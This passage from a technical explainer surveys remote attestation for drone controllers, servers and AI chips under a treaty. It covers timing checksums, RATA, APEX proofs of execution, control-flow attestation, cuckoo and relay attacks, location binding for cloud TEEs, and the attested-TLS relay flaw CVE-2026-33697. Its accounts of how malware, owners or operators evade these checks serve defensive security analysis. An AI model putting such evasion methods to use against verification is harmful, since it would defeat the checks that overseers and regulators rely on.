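That test left out the defence against copy attacks, which rewrites part of the checksum code on every iteration. The A100 has no convenient way to reload a changed instruction, so the defence cut the GPU's utilisation to 75% and left idle time that an attacker might exploit. An extra inner loop restored full utilisation, but the verifier then needed 497 seconds on one processor, or 2,337 on another, to compute the expected answer. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical, but they believe Nvidia could solve the problem with a small change to the chip.

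The checksum's coverage of memory was another weakness. The researchers calculated a 0.85% chance that the checksum never reads a given word. They called this negligible, but across 524,288 words it would leave about 4,500 unread. More reads would fix this but make the test longer.

SAGE assumes a remote attacker who can't change the hardware or firmware and doesn't use undocumented features. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the chip's instruction format themselves because Nvidia publishes little about it. A dishonest manufacturer would know of any faster instructions the researchers missed.

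To deal with helpers in the same machine, the verifier attests the GPUs in order from most to least powerful. For helpers elsewhere, Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay and suggest adjusting the number of iterations. But on a half-second checksum, a helper that is 10% faster would save about 45 milliseconds, which is plenty of time to offset network delay.

### Timing as an inspection tool

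An aviation authority could use timing to check the software on a drone's motor controller in a hangar. The inspector would connect the controller to a timer by cable, disconnect the drone's other processors and block its radio. Someone would also have to confirm that the controller is the expected chip running at the expected speed. The altered version of Pioneer's code ran only about 1% slower than the original, so an owner could hide the delay by making the processor slightly faster.

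These conditions rule out most remote uses. A drone in flight communicates by radio, with variable delays, and the authority can't tell what other computers its owner has connected to it. The answer also involves no secret, so any identical controller could give it, and the inspector has to check by sight which drone the cable is connected to.

Timing is most useful when the parties distrust the keys. If someone has stolen a controller's attestation key, a signature no longer shows whether the controller is clean, but a timed checksum still can. Ivanov and colleagues recommend using both methods, because software would then have to defeat both to escape detection. In a treaty on AI chips, inspectors could time the checksum with their own clocks and would not need to trust the other state's certificates. They would still need to examine the chips, since a state that makes its own chips could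 build one that computes the checksum faster than its specification allows.

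## From software present at boot to the command carried out

All the methods so far examine a controller's software at one moment, whether at start-up, on request or in a hangar. The *time-of-check to time-of-use gap* is the interval after a measurement in which the software can change. Malware can also run and delete itself before the measurement. Even an approved program that never changes may sit in memory without running, or run without controlling the motors.

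Suppose that malware replaces the drone's approved program for one random minute in every hour, and that the testing institute makes one instantaneous check per hour. Each check catches the malware with probability

> 1 minute / 60 minutes = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

If each hourly check has a 1 in 60 chance of catching the malware, the chance of catching it within a day is 1 − (59/60)²⁴, or about 33%. This estimate is optimistic, because the malware may control the software that receives the institute's requests. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) points out that malware can erase itself when a request arrives, which reduces the chance of detection to zero.

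The controller could instead measure itself on its own schedule, but then it would have little time for anything else. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues assume that the fastest malware needs a million clock cycles to infect the chip, act and disappear. That is an eighth of a second at 8 MHz. The chip must then never work for longer than that between measurements, and VRASED, the verified microcontroller design, takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 kilobytes. The share left for the chip's real work is at most

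> 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) ≈ 22%

An attack that only changes one output, such as a motor command, could be much faster and would leave even less.

### A record of the last change

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues propose RATA, which adds a small circuit to VRASED. The circuit detects every write to program memory, whether by the processor or by DMA, and records the latest change. The record is in the memory that VRASED measures, so the evidence covers it. Software can read the record, but trying to write to it resets the chip.

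In one version, the record is the time of the change. If it shows this morning and the last authorised update was in March, someone has altered the program since, even if every byte is correct again. Few microcontrollers have a reliable clock, however, so a second version uses the institute's nonces as timestamps:

1. At 9:00 the institute sends nonce *n₁*. The chip has just started, which counts as a change, so the hardware copies *n₁* into the record.
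2. At 10:00 the institute sends *n₂*. If the record still holds *n₁*, nobody has written to program memory since the first check.
3. If malware arrived at 9:30 and restored the program at 9:31, the hardware copies *n₂* into the record instead. The institute learns that there was a change, but not when.

The chip has to authenticate each request. Otherwise malware could clean up, send the chip *n₁* again as if it were a new request, and so restore the old record.

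The clockless version adds 57 look-up tables and 27 registers to VRASED. With this version, an institute that has already seen the whole program needs a measurement of only the 32-byte record. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that this measurement takes about 50 milliseconds on an 8 MHz chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory, compared with one second for VRASED. A controller that adjusts its motors 1,500 times a second would still miss about 75 adjustments during the measurement.

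An owner who reprograms the chip through a cable has to restart it, and RATA records every restart as a change. But changing the battery also restarts the chip, so the institute can't tell reprogramming from a battery change. The institute could attest the drone after each power-up and again after landing. If the record is the same both times, the program did not change during the flight.

RATA assumes a chip that executes instructions only from program memory. This assumption suits the motor microcontroller better than the larger processor that would run the proof checker. RATA also doesn't cover data memory. Even if the program is unchanged, it may not have run.

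### Proofs of execution

SMART, the earlier microcontroller design, could jump to a chosen program straight after measuring it. This shows that the program started, but malware could then interrupt the program and never resume it. In *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020), the chip runs the code first and then attests it. The result is a *proof of execution*, evidence that particular code ran from start to finish after the request and produced the accompanying output.

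On the drone, the code could be the microcontroller's routine that accepts a command only with a valid authentication code from the proof checker. APEX would work as follows:

1. The institute sends a nonce, the first and last addresses of the code, and the addresses of an area for its output.
2. Ordinary software stores these settings in a reserved area and jumps to the code's first instruction. The hardware sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1. No software can write to this flag.
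3. The code runs to its last instruction and leaves its output in the output area.
4. VRASED's routine computes an HMAC over the code, the output and the settings, including the nonce and the flag.
5. The institute computes the same HMAC from its own copy of the code, the output it received and a flag of 1. It accepts the proof if the two match.

Until the HMAC is complete, the hardware sets the flag back to 0 if any of these things happens:

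- the processor enters the code after its first instruction or leaves it before its last;
- an interrupt arrives, or DMA is active, while the code is running;
- anything writes to the code or the settings;
- anything except the code writes to the output area;
- the chip resets.

If malware runs its own version of the routine and then restores the approved code before the measurement, writing that code clears the flag. Storing the nonce also clears the flag, so malware can't run the approved routine in advance and use that run when a nonce arrives. Only a new run from the first instruction can set the flag to 1 again. These rules also tie the output to the code, since nothing else could have written to the output area and neither the code nor the output has changed since the run.

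*Tiny-CFA* (2020) explains that if the flag is 0, either the code did not run or something tampered with it or its output. Malware can therefore prevent a proof, but it can't forge one without breaking VRASED.

In an earlier version of the same work, *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) report that the design needs 12% more look-up tables and 2% more registers than VRASED alone. Producing a proof takes up to 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz. They built a fire sensor with one routine that reads the temperature and humidity and another that sounds a buzzer for two seconds. A fire department can ask the sensor to run either routine and prove that it did.

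An aviation authority needs to know that the approved routine ran and, unlike the fire department, that nothing else drove the motors. A proof of execution can't show the second, because malware could run the approved routine whenever the institute asked and send its own commands the rest of the time. The drone therefore also needs hardware that reserves the motor addresses for the approved routine, as TrustLite's access table can.

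### Interruptions and deadlines

A flight controller has to respond to interrupts to keep the drone level, but any interrupt during execution invalidates an APEX proof. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* describes an earlier extension, *ASAP* (2022), which lets the attested program handle its own interrupts but not those of other programs. It then presents a more flexible system, PEARTS, for a commercial Arm microcontroller with TrustZone. PEARTS works with unmodified FreeRTOS, a common operating system that divides the processor's time between tasks.

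When FreeRTOS pauses the attested task, trusted code in TrustZone locks the task's memory and the peripherals it uses. If another program tries to use them, the trusted code logs the attempt and then allows it, because blocking it might stop something urgent. The trusted code also times and logs every pause, using a clock that other software can't change. When the task ends, the trusted code signs the task's hash, the nonce, the output and both logs.

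The institute can reject the output if the log shows interference or if a pause was too long. A half-second pause might not matter for a thermometer, but it could crash a drone. PEARTS makes the delay visible but doesn't stop a compromised operating system from denying the task processor time.

PEARTS slowed eight test programs by 10.6% to 19.8% in the simplest case, and by up to 26.8% when more tasks competed for the processor. The logs took up 84 to 244 bytes. A long flight would produce many more entries than the 2.4 kilobytes of reserved memory can hold, so the drone would have to send partial reports or check the pauses itself against limits set by the institute.

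Logging interference without blocking it is sensible for a sensor, because the institute can throw away the readings, but it is a poor choice for a motor. If malware took over the motor port in flight, PEARTS would record this and release the port, and the authority might read the log only after the drone had crossed the airport. Blocking the malware would enforce the rule, but the drone might then fall. A designer could block access to the motor port and switch to a small landing routine, but that routine would also have to be certified.

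### Attesting the path through a program

A proof of execution doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. An attacker can still exploit a bug with return-oriented programming, which runs fragments of approved code out of order. *Control-flow attestation* adds evidence of the path the processor took through the code.

C-FLAT, which Tigist Abera and colleagues published in 2016, hashes the path in much the same way as a TPM extends a register. Each time the program jumps to a new destination *d*, C-FLAT computes

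> new = H(old || *d*)

It hashes each path through a loop separately and counts the repetitions, so an extra pass changes the count but not the hash. The institute then compares the hashes with those of valid paths, but there may be too many valid paths to list. A program with 40 two-way branches in a row has 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) add in *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* that a wrong hash doesn't reveal which path the attacker took, so the institute can't use it to find the bug.

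More detailed records avoid some of these problems but take far more space. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) reports that C-FLAT produced 1,527 bytes during a 1.2-second run of a syringe pump program. Blast, a later system that records a numbered path through each function, produced 257,756 bytes in 38 seconds on another program. At that rate, a twenty-minute flight would produce about 8 megabytes, more than a microcontroller can store.

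ENOLA records the occurrence of *basic blocks*, which are stretches of code without a jump, and adds one hash for forward jumps and another for returns. The size of its report depends on the number of blocks in the program and not on how long the program runs. Its reports averaged 397 bytes on a set of test programs, compared with 21,009 for Blast. But Armanuzzaman and colleagues found in their own analysis that the verifier's work can still grow exponentially with program size in the worst case.

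Tyler and colleagues compress the full log without losing any information. The institute predicts which paths and addresses will be common and gives the device short symbols for them. Combined with earlier methods, this made logs up to 99.7% smaller.

RunPBA, the system for unmodified Arm chips, does not send the path, because the device checks its own jumps. This keeps overhead low, but the institute has to rely on the device's checks. Cirne and colleagues describe several ways to bypass them. The code that protects a return address often depends on the position of the stack, the memory that holds return addresses. An attacker who reads one valid code may be able to reuse it in another function call with the stack in the same position. Arm's microcontrollers have fewer keys than its larger processors and use them for longer, which makes this reuse easier.

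A verified proof checker needs control-flow attestation less than ordinary software does. The theorem about cake_lpr's machine code already shows that no input file can divert the program's control flow, provided that nothing else can write to its memory. Control-flow attestation is more useful for the radio driver and the drone's other unverified software, which have no such theorem.

### Changing the data but not the path

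Suppose the drone's controller compares the altitude with a limit of 120 metres and makes the drone descend if it is too high. An attacker could change the stored limit to 1,200 metres without altering any instructions. At 500 metres, the program would then take the same branch as on a lawful flight at 100 metres, so the path and its hash would both be valid. Armanuzzaman and colleagues exclude such *data-only attacks* from the threats that ENOLA addresses.

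APEX prevents other software from changing the routine's data while it runs, but an attacker could change the limit beforehand. The simplest defence is to store the limit in the measured code, where changing it would change the HMAC. That doesn't work for values that change during a flight, such as the latest position or remaining battery.

LiteHAX, which needs custom hardware, records data-flow events as well as jumps. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues estimate that adding it to an MSP430 would nearly double the chip's look-up tables and add about three times as many registers as the chip already has. LiteHAX would also need 150 kilobytes of dedicated memory, more than twice what the chip can address. It makes more sense to keep the routine that controls the motors small enough to prove correct, and to stop other programs from writing to its data.

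### From the checker to the motor

A proof of execution can show that the approved routine wrote the right value to the memory address that controls a buzzer or a motor, but not what happened beyond the chip's pin. The fire sensor's proof would still be valid if someone had cut the wire to the buzzer.

For the drone, the authority also has to know that the motors have no other source of commands. An inspector would need to look for a second radio receiver for manual control, a debugging port that can write to memory, or a maintenance connector on the *speed controllers*, the circuits that turn commands into current for the motors. If a speed controller has its own processor, the authority needs attestation of its software too.

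The speed controllers could accept only commands with a valid HMAC, so an owner couldn't control them just by connecting another computer to their inputs. They would need a hardware circuit to compute the HMAC, since software is too slow. An owner could still replace the speed controllers, because any circuit that supplies the right current can drive the motor. Sealing the motor and its electronics in one tamper-resistant unit would make this harder, but it would also make repairs more expensive. An AI chip has an advantage here, since its designers can put the checker on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it controls.

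### False sensor readings

The checker's inputs cause a similar problem. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues conclude that a fire department can trust a reading that comes with a proof of execution, because the code specifies which port it read. The proof prevents malware from inventing a temperature, but someone could still lower the reading by holding ice against the sensor. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* acknowledges that physical conditions can influence the inputs, but its guarantee doesn't cover those conditions.

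On the drone, the checker's processor should read the satellite receiver directly. If the position first passed through the autopilot, a compromised autopilot could falsely report that the drone was over an empty field and supply a valid proof about flying there. Reading the receiver directly prevents this, but an owner could still deceive the checker with a transmitter that imitates the satellite signals.

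A second sensor can expose some false signals. The drone can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, without any outside signal, and refuse to continue if the two positions disagree. But these estimates drift. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure) gives a position error of

> ½ × 0.01 × *t*²

which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The comparison would catch a sudden two-kilometre jump, but an owner who shifted the false position gradually could stay within the drift. A cautious rule would let *ε*, the sensor error in the airspace proof, grow at the same rate whenever nothing else confirmed the satellite position. The drone would then have to keep further and further from the airport, and eventually land.

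## Showing that the evidence comes from the right machine

An owner with two drones could mount a *relay attack*. The owner leaves one drone's controller on a workbench, running the approved checker, and flies the other drone without a checker. When the testing institute sends a challenge to the flying drone, that drone forwards it by radio to the controller on the workbench and returns the controller's answer. The signature is genuine and the approved checker is running, but on the workbench rather than in the drone that was challenged.

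### The cuckoo attack

Parno described the problem in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* and named it the *cuckoo attack*, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. In Parno's example, Alice uses a small device that she trusts, such as a USB fob, to check her computer. Malware on the computer forwards the fob's challenge to a computer that the attacker owns. The attacker's computer has a genuine TPM and has started approved software, so its answer passes every check. Alice then trusts the infected computer and types her password into it.

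The nonce rules out old answers but not answers from elsewhere, because the distant TPM can receive it and sign it as the protocol requires. The manufacturer's certificate shows only that the key belongs to some TPM. Direct anonymous attestation makes the problem worse because it is designed to hide which TPM signed.

Parno wrote out Alice's reasoning in formal logic to find the faulty step. It is the rule that if computer *c* reports TPM *t* as its own, then *t* is in *c*:

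> ComputerSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

Alice guards her computer, so she would trust any TPM inside it, and therefore the computer. But the TPM in question is also in the attacker's machine, where nobody should trust it. Alice can thus prove both that her computer is trustworthy and that it isn't. One way to remove the contradiction is to rely on a person *p* instead of the computer:

> TrustedPerson(*p*) and PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

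A suitable *p* is hard to find for a drone. Alice can vouch for her own computer, but the person with the drone is the one the authority is checking. Public kiosks are a closer comparison. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2017) points out that kiosks are open to undetected physical attack because they are less closely controlled than personal computers.

### Labels, inspections and lists

The manufacturer could print a hash of the TPM's key on the computer's case, as a barcode or a string of characters. Alice would then accept evidence only from the TPM that holds that key. Parno considered the printed string the best remedy that manufacturers might realistically adopt, but he thought a special port wired directly to the TPM would be the most secure. An ordinary USB port would not work, because software on the computer controls its traffic.

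An attacker can cover a kiosk's barcode with another, and a drone's owner can do the same or move the controller to a different drone. An inspector would therefore have to open the drone when the controller is installed, read the key through a cable and seal the case. The authority could then add the key to a list of admitted devices.

Without a list of registered controllers, one controller running the certified checker could supply the evidence for any number of drones. The list makes cheating more expensive, because an owner who registers ten drones needs ten such controllers. But the owner can still move a registered controller to the workbench after the inspector leaves, so the list depends on the seals, which someone has to come back and check.

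### Distance bounding

Parno shows that cutting the network connection isn't enough. The malware then can't get answers from another machine, but an attacker who owns a TPM can extract its key and give the key to the malware in advance.

A *distance-bounding* protocol instead relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives after *t* seconds and the device needs at least *p* seconds to compute it, the device is no further away than

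> *d* = *c* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. An error of one microsecond in *p* changes the answer by 150 metres. According to Parno, TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, with considerable variation within and between brands. Light could circle the earth almost four times while the TPM was signing. Even a variation of 10 milliseconds would hide a relay to a machine 1,500 kilometres away.

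The usual solution is to keep slow cryptography out of the timed part. In Stefan Brands and David Chaum's protocol, the device first commits to a string of random bits. The verifier then sends single bits, and the device immediately combines each with the next bit of its string and returns the result. The device signs the exchange afterwards. A machine that is too far away has to guess each reply, and would guess 20 in a row correctly about once in a million attempts. TPMs have no circuit for this exchange.

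Such a circuit could show that a chip is in a particular building, but it would be much less useful for a drone, because the owner could have the drone carry the honest controller as cargo, a few centimetres from the one that drives the motors.

### Why location matters for servers

Server processors with trusted execution environments are designed for cloud data centres. They encrypt memory, but their makers' threat models explicitly exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware while it is running. In 2025, researchers showed with attacks such as TEE.fail that an attacker could extract attestation keys from these machines using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were out of scope. Microcode updates can't fix the memory encryption.

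Evidence from one of these processors is therefore trustworthy only if nobody hostile has physical access to the machine, and ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable processor could run it in a basement and produce evidence just like that from Google's data centre. The article also treats *custody*, meaning who physically controls the hardware, as a separate condition of trust alongside memory encryption and measurement. After the attacks, every affected network that published a response either already restricted which operators could join or began to do so.

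### Binding a virtual machine to the host's TPM

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), which combines evidence from two sources. Intel's keys authenticate the processor, and the cloud provider signs a certificate for the host's TPM. DCEA is mainly designed to counter an attacker who runs a virtual machine at home but forwards all requests for TPM evidence to a genuine cloud server.

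The stronger version is for a rented server on which the tenant installs all the software:

1. As the server starts, Intel's TXT, a processor feature for measured boot, records the *hypervisor* (the software that runs virtual machines) in the physical TPM. It also records a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for a virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while the physical TPM's registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a digest of the public half.
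3. The virtual machine puts a hash of that public key in its own evidence, which it obtains from Intel's TDX.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, the nonce, the provider's certificate and the hash. It also compares the measurements that appear in both sets of evidence.

The provider's certificate identifies the machine, which measurements can't do because any two servers with the same software produce the same values. The virtual machine can hash only the key that its host supplies, and a dishonest host could supply a key from a distant server. The scheme therefore seems to depend on the cloud server's approved software refusing to serve virtual machines hosted elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues prove their guarantee for an attacker who controls the host's software but cannot touch the hardware.

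DCEA has an estimated total delay of about 0.6 seconds. On Google Cloud, the virtual TPM took 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, TDX took 0.05 seconds to produce its evidence, and comparing the measurements took another 0.2 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and TDX on a local server took about 1.1, so the stronger version could take nearly 1.9 seconds, including the comparison, if the steps ran one after another. That delay is acceptable at the start of a session. DCEA is a prototype, and of the five cloud providers the researchers compared, only Google had everything that both versions need.

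### Signing the chip's identity

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a way to identify the machine without a TPM. Each major server TEE has a unique chip identifier, which appears in its evidence or in the maker's certificates. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that identifier with its own key. A verifier appraises the evidence as usual, then checks that the chip identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

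An attacker can copy the organisation's public certificates to a server in a garage, but that server has a different identifier. Extracting its attestation key doesn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the same wrong identifier. Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation to protect them. When the organisation sells a server, it can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

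The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, which is 36% as long as ordinary verification takes, and every operation took less than 10 milliseconds. TEE Anchor is also a prototype. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, but Sakurai emulated the Arm hardware because none was on sale.

Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsement* (POE) works in much the same way. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies it in the format that the IETF is drafting for reference values. The owner, or a service acting for the owner, signs a statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to a named organisation. Intel does not sign it. The verifier again compares two identifiers and checks a signature, which should take milliseconds.

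POE uses an identifier that changes after a factory reset, so a provider can cancel old endorsements by resetting a server before selling it. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider sells a server after one year and forgets to reset it, the buyer has a valid endorsement for four more years. The provider could revoke the certificate behind the signature, but that would also cancel every other endorsement that depends on it.

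Unlike DCEA, POE gives no evidence about the hypervisor, but it is easier to deploy, and Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, reports that Google now has a public registry instead, where anyone can look up a processor's identifier to see whether the processor belongs to Google.

### A registry with several signatories

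The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies and blockchain projects, keeps a registry that doesn't rely on one operator's signature. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, each entry links a hardware identifier to a facility, and several members check and sign it. Sakurai adds that new entries need a majority vote.

Showing that the evidence comes from the right machine mainly takes human labour. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three planned levels of assurance, of which only the first was in operation. At that level, people confirm in person that a particular provider controls a particular processor, which is hard to do for a large cloud. The second level would add DCEA, and the third would add continuous monitoring.

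A witness or a signature establishes where a machine was on a certain day. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in a paper also called *Mind the Gap*, warn that a colluding operator could later carry an endorsed server out of the building. The server would keep producing valid evidence from its new location until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory.

### When the operator is under inspection

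All these schemes require the relying party to trust whoever runs the site. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is plausible for a company with thousands of customers and little interest in what any one of them computes. Google's data centres also have armed guards and biometric locks, so an outsider would struggle to attach anything to a server.

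The argument is weaker when a government is involved. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. These letters don't order anyone to tamper with a processor, but they show that a provider may have to act against a customer in secret. Under a treaty on AI chips, the government with power over the data centre could be the party that wants to cheat.

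An AI company with its own data centre might want to cheat too. It could sign a truthful statement that the chips are in its building, but its own engineers could attack them there, because the guards who keep strangers out would let the engineers in.

The signature should therefore come from someone the operator doesn't control. Sakurai's design lets any organisation issue certificates, so an inspectorate could issue them if it also watched the machines with seals, cameras or resident staff. For a treaty, the alliance's approach seems better still, with inspectors from rival states signing each entry. Visiting every processor would also be more practical at a few large AI sites than across the world's public clouds.

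### A drone has no guarded site

A drone is in its owner's shed most of the time. If the authority trusted only drones kept by a trusted party, it would have to take them away from their owners, so it has to rely on seals, periodic inspections and tamper-resistant hardware.

Relays are also more useful to a drone's owner than to a dishonest cloud operator. A hospital can encrypt its records with a key that only the attested virtual machine holds. If a dishonest server relays the challenge to an honest one, only the honest one can read the records, though some relay attacks on the encrypted connection itself can get around this. The aviation authority has no records to protect. It needs to know that the drone in the air is the one that answered the challenge, and encryption can't show that.

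A visible test would also fail to show that the registered controller is inside the drone. An officer on the ground could ask the drone overhead to flash its lights in a pattern that only a registered controller could compute, but the controller on the workbench could compute the pattern and radio it to the drone.

Speed controllers that accept only authenticated commands would help more, because the drone couldn't fly without the registered controller's approval, even if that controller were on a workbench. An inspector would then need to check the speed controllers as well as the registered controller's seal.

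## Formal proofs about attestation protocols and implementations

A hospital that sends records to an attested virtual machine needs to know that the machine at the other end of its encrypted connection is the one that produced the attestation evidence. In 2026, researchers using an automated proof tool showed that several products did not establish this. The aviation authority would have the same problem if it sent a drone anything valuable, such as the tokens that keep the drone's hardware working.

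### What each kind of proof covers

A formal proof about attestation may concern a protocol, a program or a hardware design:

| Subject | Typical conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | An attacker who controls the network can't make a verifier accept false evidence | The cryptography is unbreakable, and honest devices follow the protocol |
| Program | The code does what its specification says and never misuses memory | The specification is right, and the compiler and processor behave as modelled |
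| Hardware design | No software can read the key | The finished chip matches the design, and nobody tampers with it |

VRASED, the verified microcontroller design, has proofs about both its code and its hardware. For protocols, researchers mostly use two tools, ProVerif and Tamarin. Both treat messages as symbols. The attacker can read, drop, alter and replay any message, but can decrypt one only with the right key. An engineer writes down the steps that the testing institute and the controller follow, and then a property that should always hold, such as

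> the institute accepts (*n*, *m*) → the controller signed (*n*, *m*) earlier

where *n* is the nonce and *m* the measurement. ProVerif turns the steps into logical rules about what the attacker can learn, and searches for a way to break the property. Tamarin works backwards from a violation, and its user can help by supplying intermediate lemmas. Either tool may run forever, and ProVerif sometimes reports an attack that isn't real. But a completed proof covers any number of simultaneous exchanges, which no amount of testing can do.

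### Attestation inside an encrypted connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A connection begins with a *handshake*:

1. The client sends a random number and a value *gˣ*, keeping *x* secret.
2. The server replies with *gʸ*, keeping *y* secret. Both sides can now compute *gˣʸ*, but an eavesdropper can't. They derive their encryption keys from it.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs a record of the handshake with the matching private key.
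4. Both sides confirm that they have the same keys, and data can flow.

In *attested TLS*, the server also sends evidence of what software it is running. The processor signs this evidence, which includes a field called *report data* that the server's software can set to any value. The designs differ in what the software puts in that field and when.

If the server obtains its evidence before the handshake, the evidence can't contain a nonce from the client, so an attacker may be able to replay old evidence. Cocos AI, a system for confidential computing, therefore obtained its evidence during the handshake. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe how this worked in *TLS and TEEs*. The client sent a 64-byte nonce. The server created a new key pair, hashed the public key and the nonce together, and asked the processor for evidence with that hash as its report data. It then put the evidence in its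 certificate, and the client recomputed the hash.

The nonce showed that the evidence was new, and the public key showed that an attested machine had chosen that key. But neither depends on *gˣʸ*, the secret that protects the hospital's records.

### Seven insecure bindings

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif to examine seven choices of report data for evidence that a server sends during the handshake:

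| Report data | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's AI service, originally |
| Separate attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Nonce and early exporter | – |
| Nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| Nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

The property that they wanted was, for any evidence *e* and secrets *s* and *s′*,

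> client accepts *e* with secret *s*, and server issues *e* with secret *s′* → *s* = *s′*

The secret can be *gˣʸ* (level 1), the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages (level 2) or the key that encrypts its data (level 3). Reaching a higher level implies reaching the lower ones. All seven choices were insecure, and *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of the products reached even level 1.

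The easiest attack is a relay, which works when the report data contains only a random number. The client accepts a genuine server's evidence but encrypts its records with a key that it shares with the attacker. The early exporter, a value that both sides compute at the start of the handshake, doesn't prevent this. Unless the two sides already share a key, it depends only on the client's first message, which the attacker has seen.

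If the report data includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the server's private key. With it, the attacker can choose a new *y*, sign the handshake and present the genuine evidence. All the client's checks succeed, although the client now shares *gˣʸ* with the attacker.

### How much the stolen key matters

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the attack on Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. The severity score was 7.5 out of 10, and vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the attack as complex and requiring local access.

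Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, accepted the finding but replied that their protocol was secure if the private key never left the trusted execution environment. Their reply has merit because Cocos AI made a new key for every connection, so an attacker had to extract the key while the client was waiting. Someone who could read the virtual machine's memory that quickly might also be able to take the records.

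The reply is weaker for systems that keep a key for longer or receive it from another machine. An attacker may also be able to guess the key without breaking into the virtual machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. Such a fault could make a key predictable, though the paper doesn't claim that it broke any attested TLS product.

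Anjuna, which sells a competing design, also responded. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw is not in the hardware root of trust. That is correct, since the processors signed true statements and the clients drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack, and Sardar reports that the company's reviewers used no formal methods. A reviewer reading the code would see a valid signature, a new random number and approved measurements. ProVerif found the missing link between the evidence and the connection because someone had specified, as a property to check, that the two secrets must be equal.

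### Fixes and open questions by late 2026

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and the CVE was published in March 2026. Cocos AI then adopted a new design that ties the evidence to the handshake keys, which Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* calls level 2 binding. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype, and the IETF draft's authors withdrew it. In September Privasys, whose products had the same flaw, switched to attestation after the handshake. Its client software needed version 0.5.0 or later, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (October 2026).

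In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reported that earlier versions of Contrast accepted valid evidence from any machine with the expected software, so an attacker who had extracted secrets from a server anywhere could impersonate another. Restricting Contrast to known machines would block that attack but would not by itself tie the evidence to the connection.

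Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries against attestation during the handshake, but there are fewer separate flaws, because three entries describe the original problem in Cocos AI. Some of the others are not problems with the protocol's design. According to one advisory, with a score of 9.1, Cocos AI could accept AMD evidence whose report data was empty or missing. A protocol proof would not catch this, because it assumes that the client performs every check.

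Sardar and colleagues want vendors to attest after the handshake. Both sides can then derive a value from the connection's secrets, and the server can put it in the report data. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the server, each with its own secrets, so the value in the server's evidence won't match the client's, even if the attacker has stolen the server's TLS key. *Application Layer Attestation* (2026), an IETF draft, describes such a protocol, in which the server sends its evidence in an extra authentication message over the existing connection.

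Their other argument is that a long connection needs new evidence from time to time, so software has to support attestation after the handshake anyway. But the client must wait for the evidence before sending its data, and every new connection needs new evidence. Flashbots adopted this kind of binding and then reconsidered, and its *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* calls it a poor fit for large deployments where delay matters.

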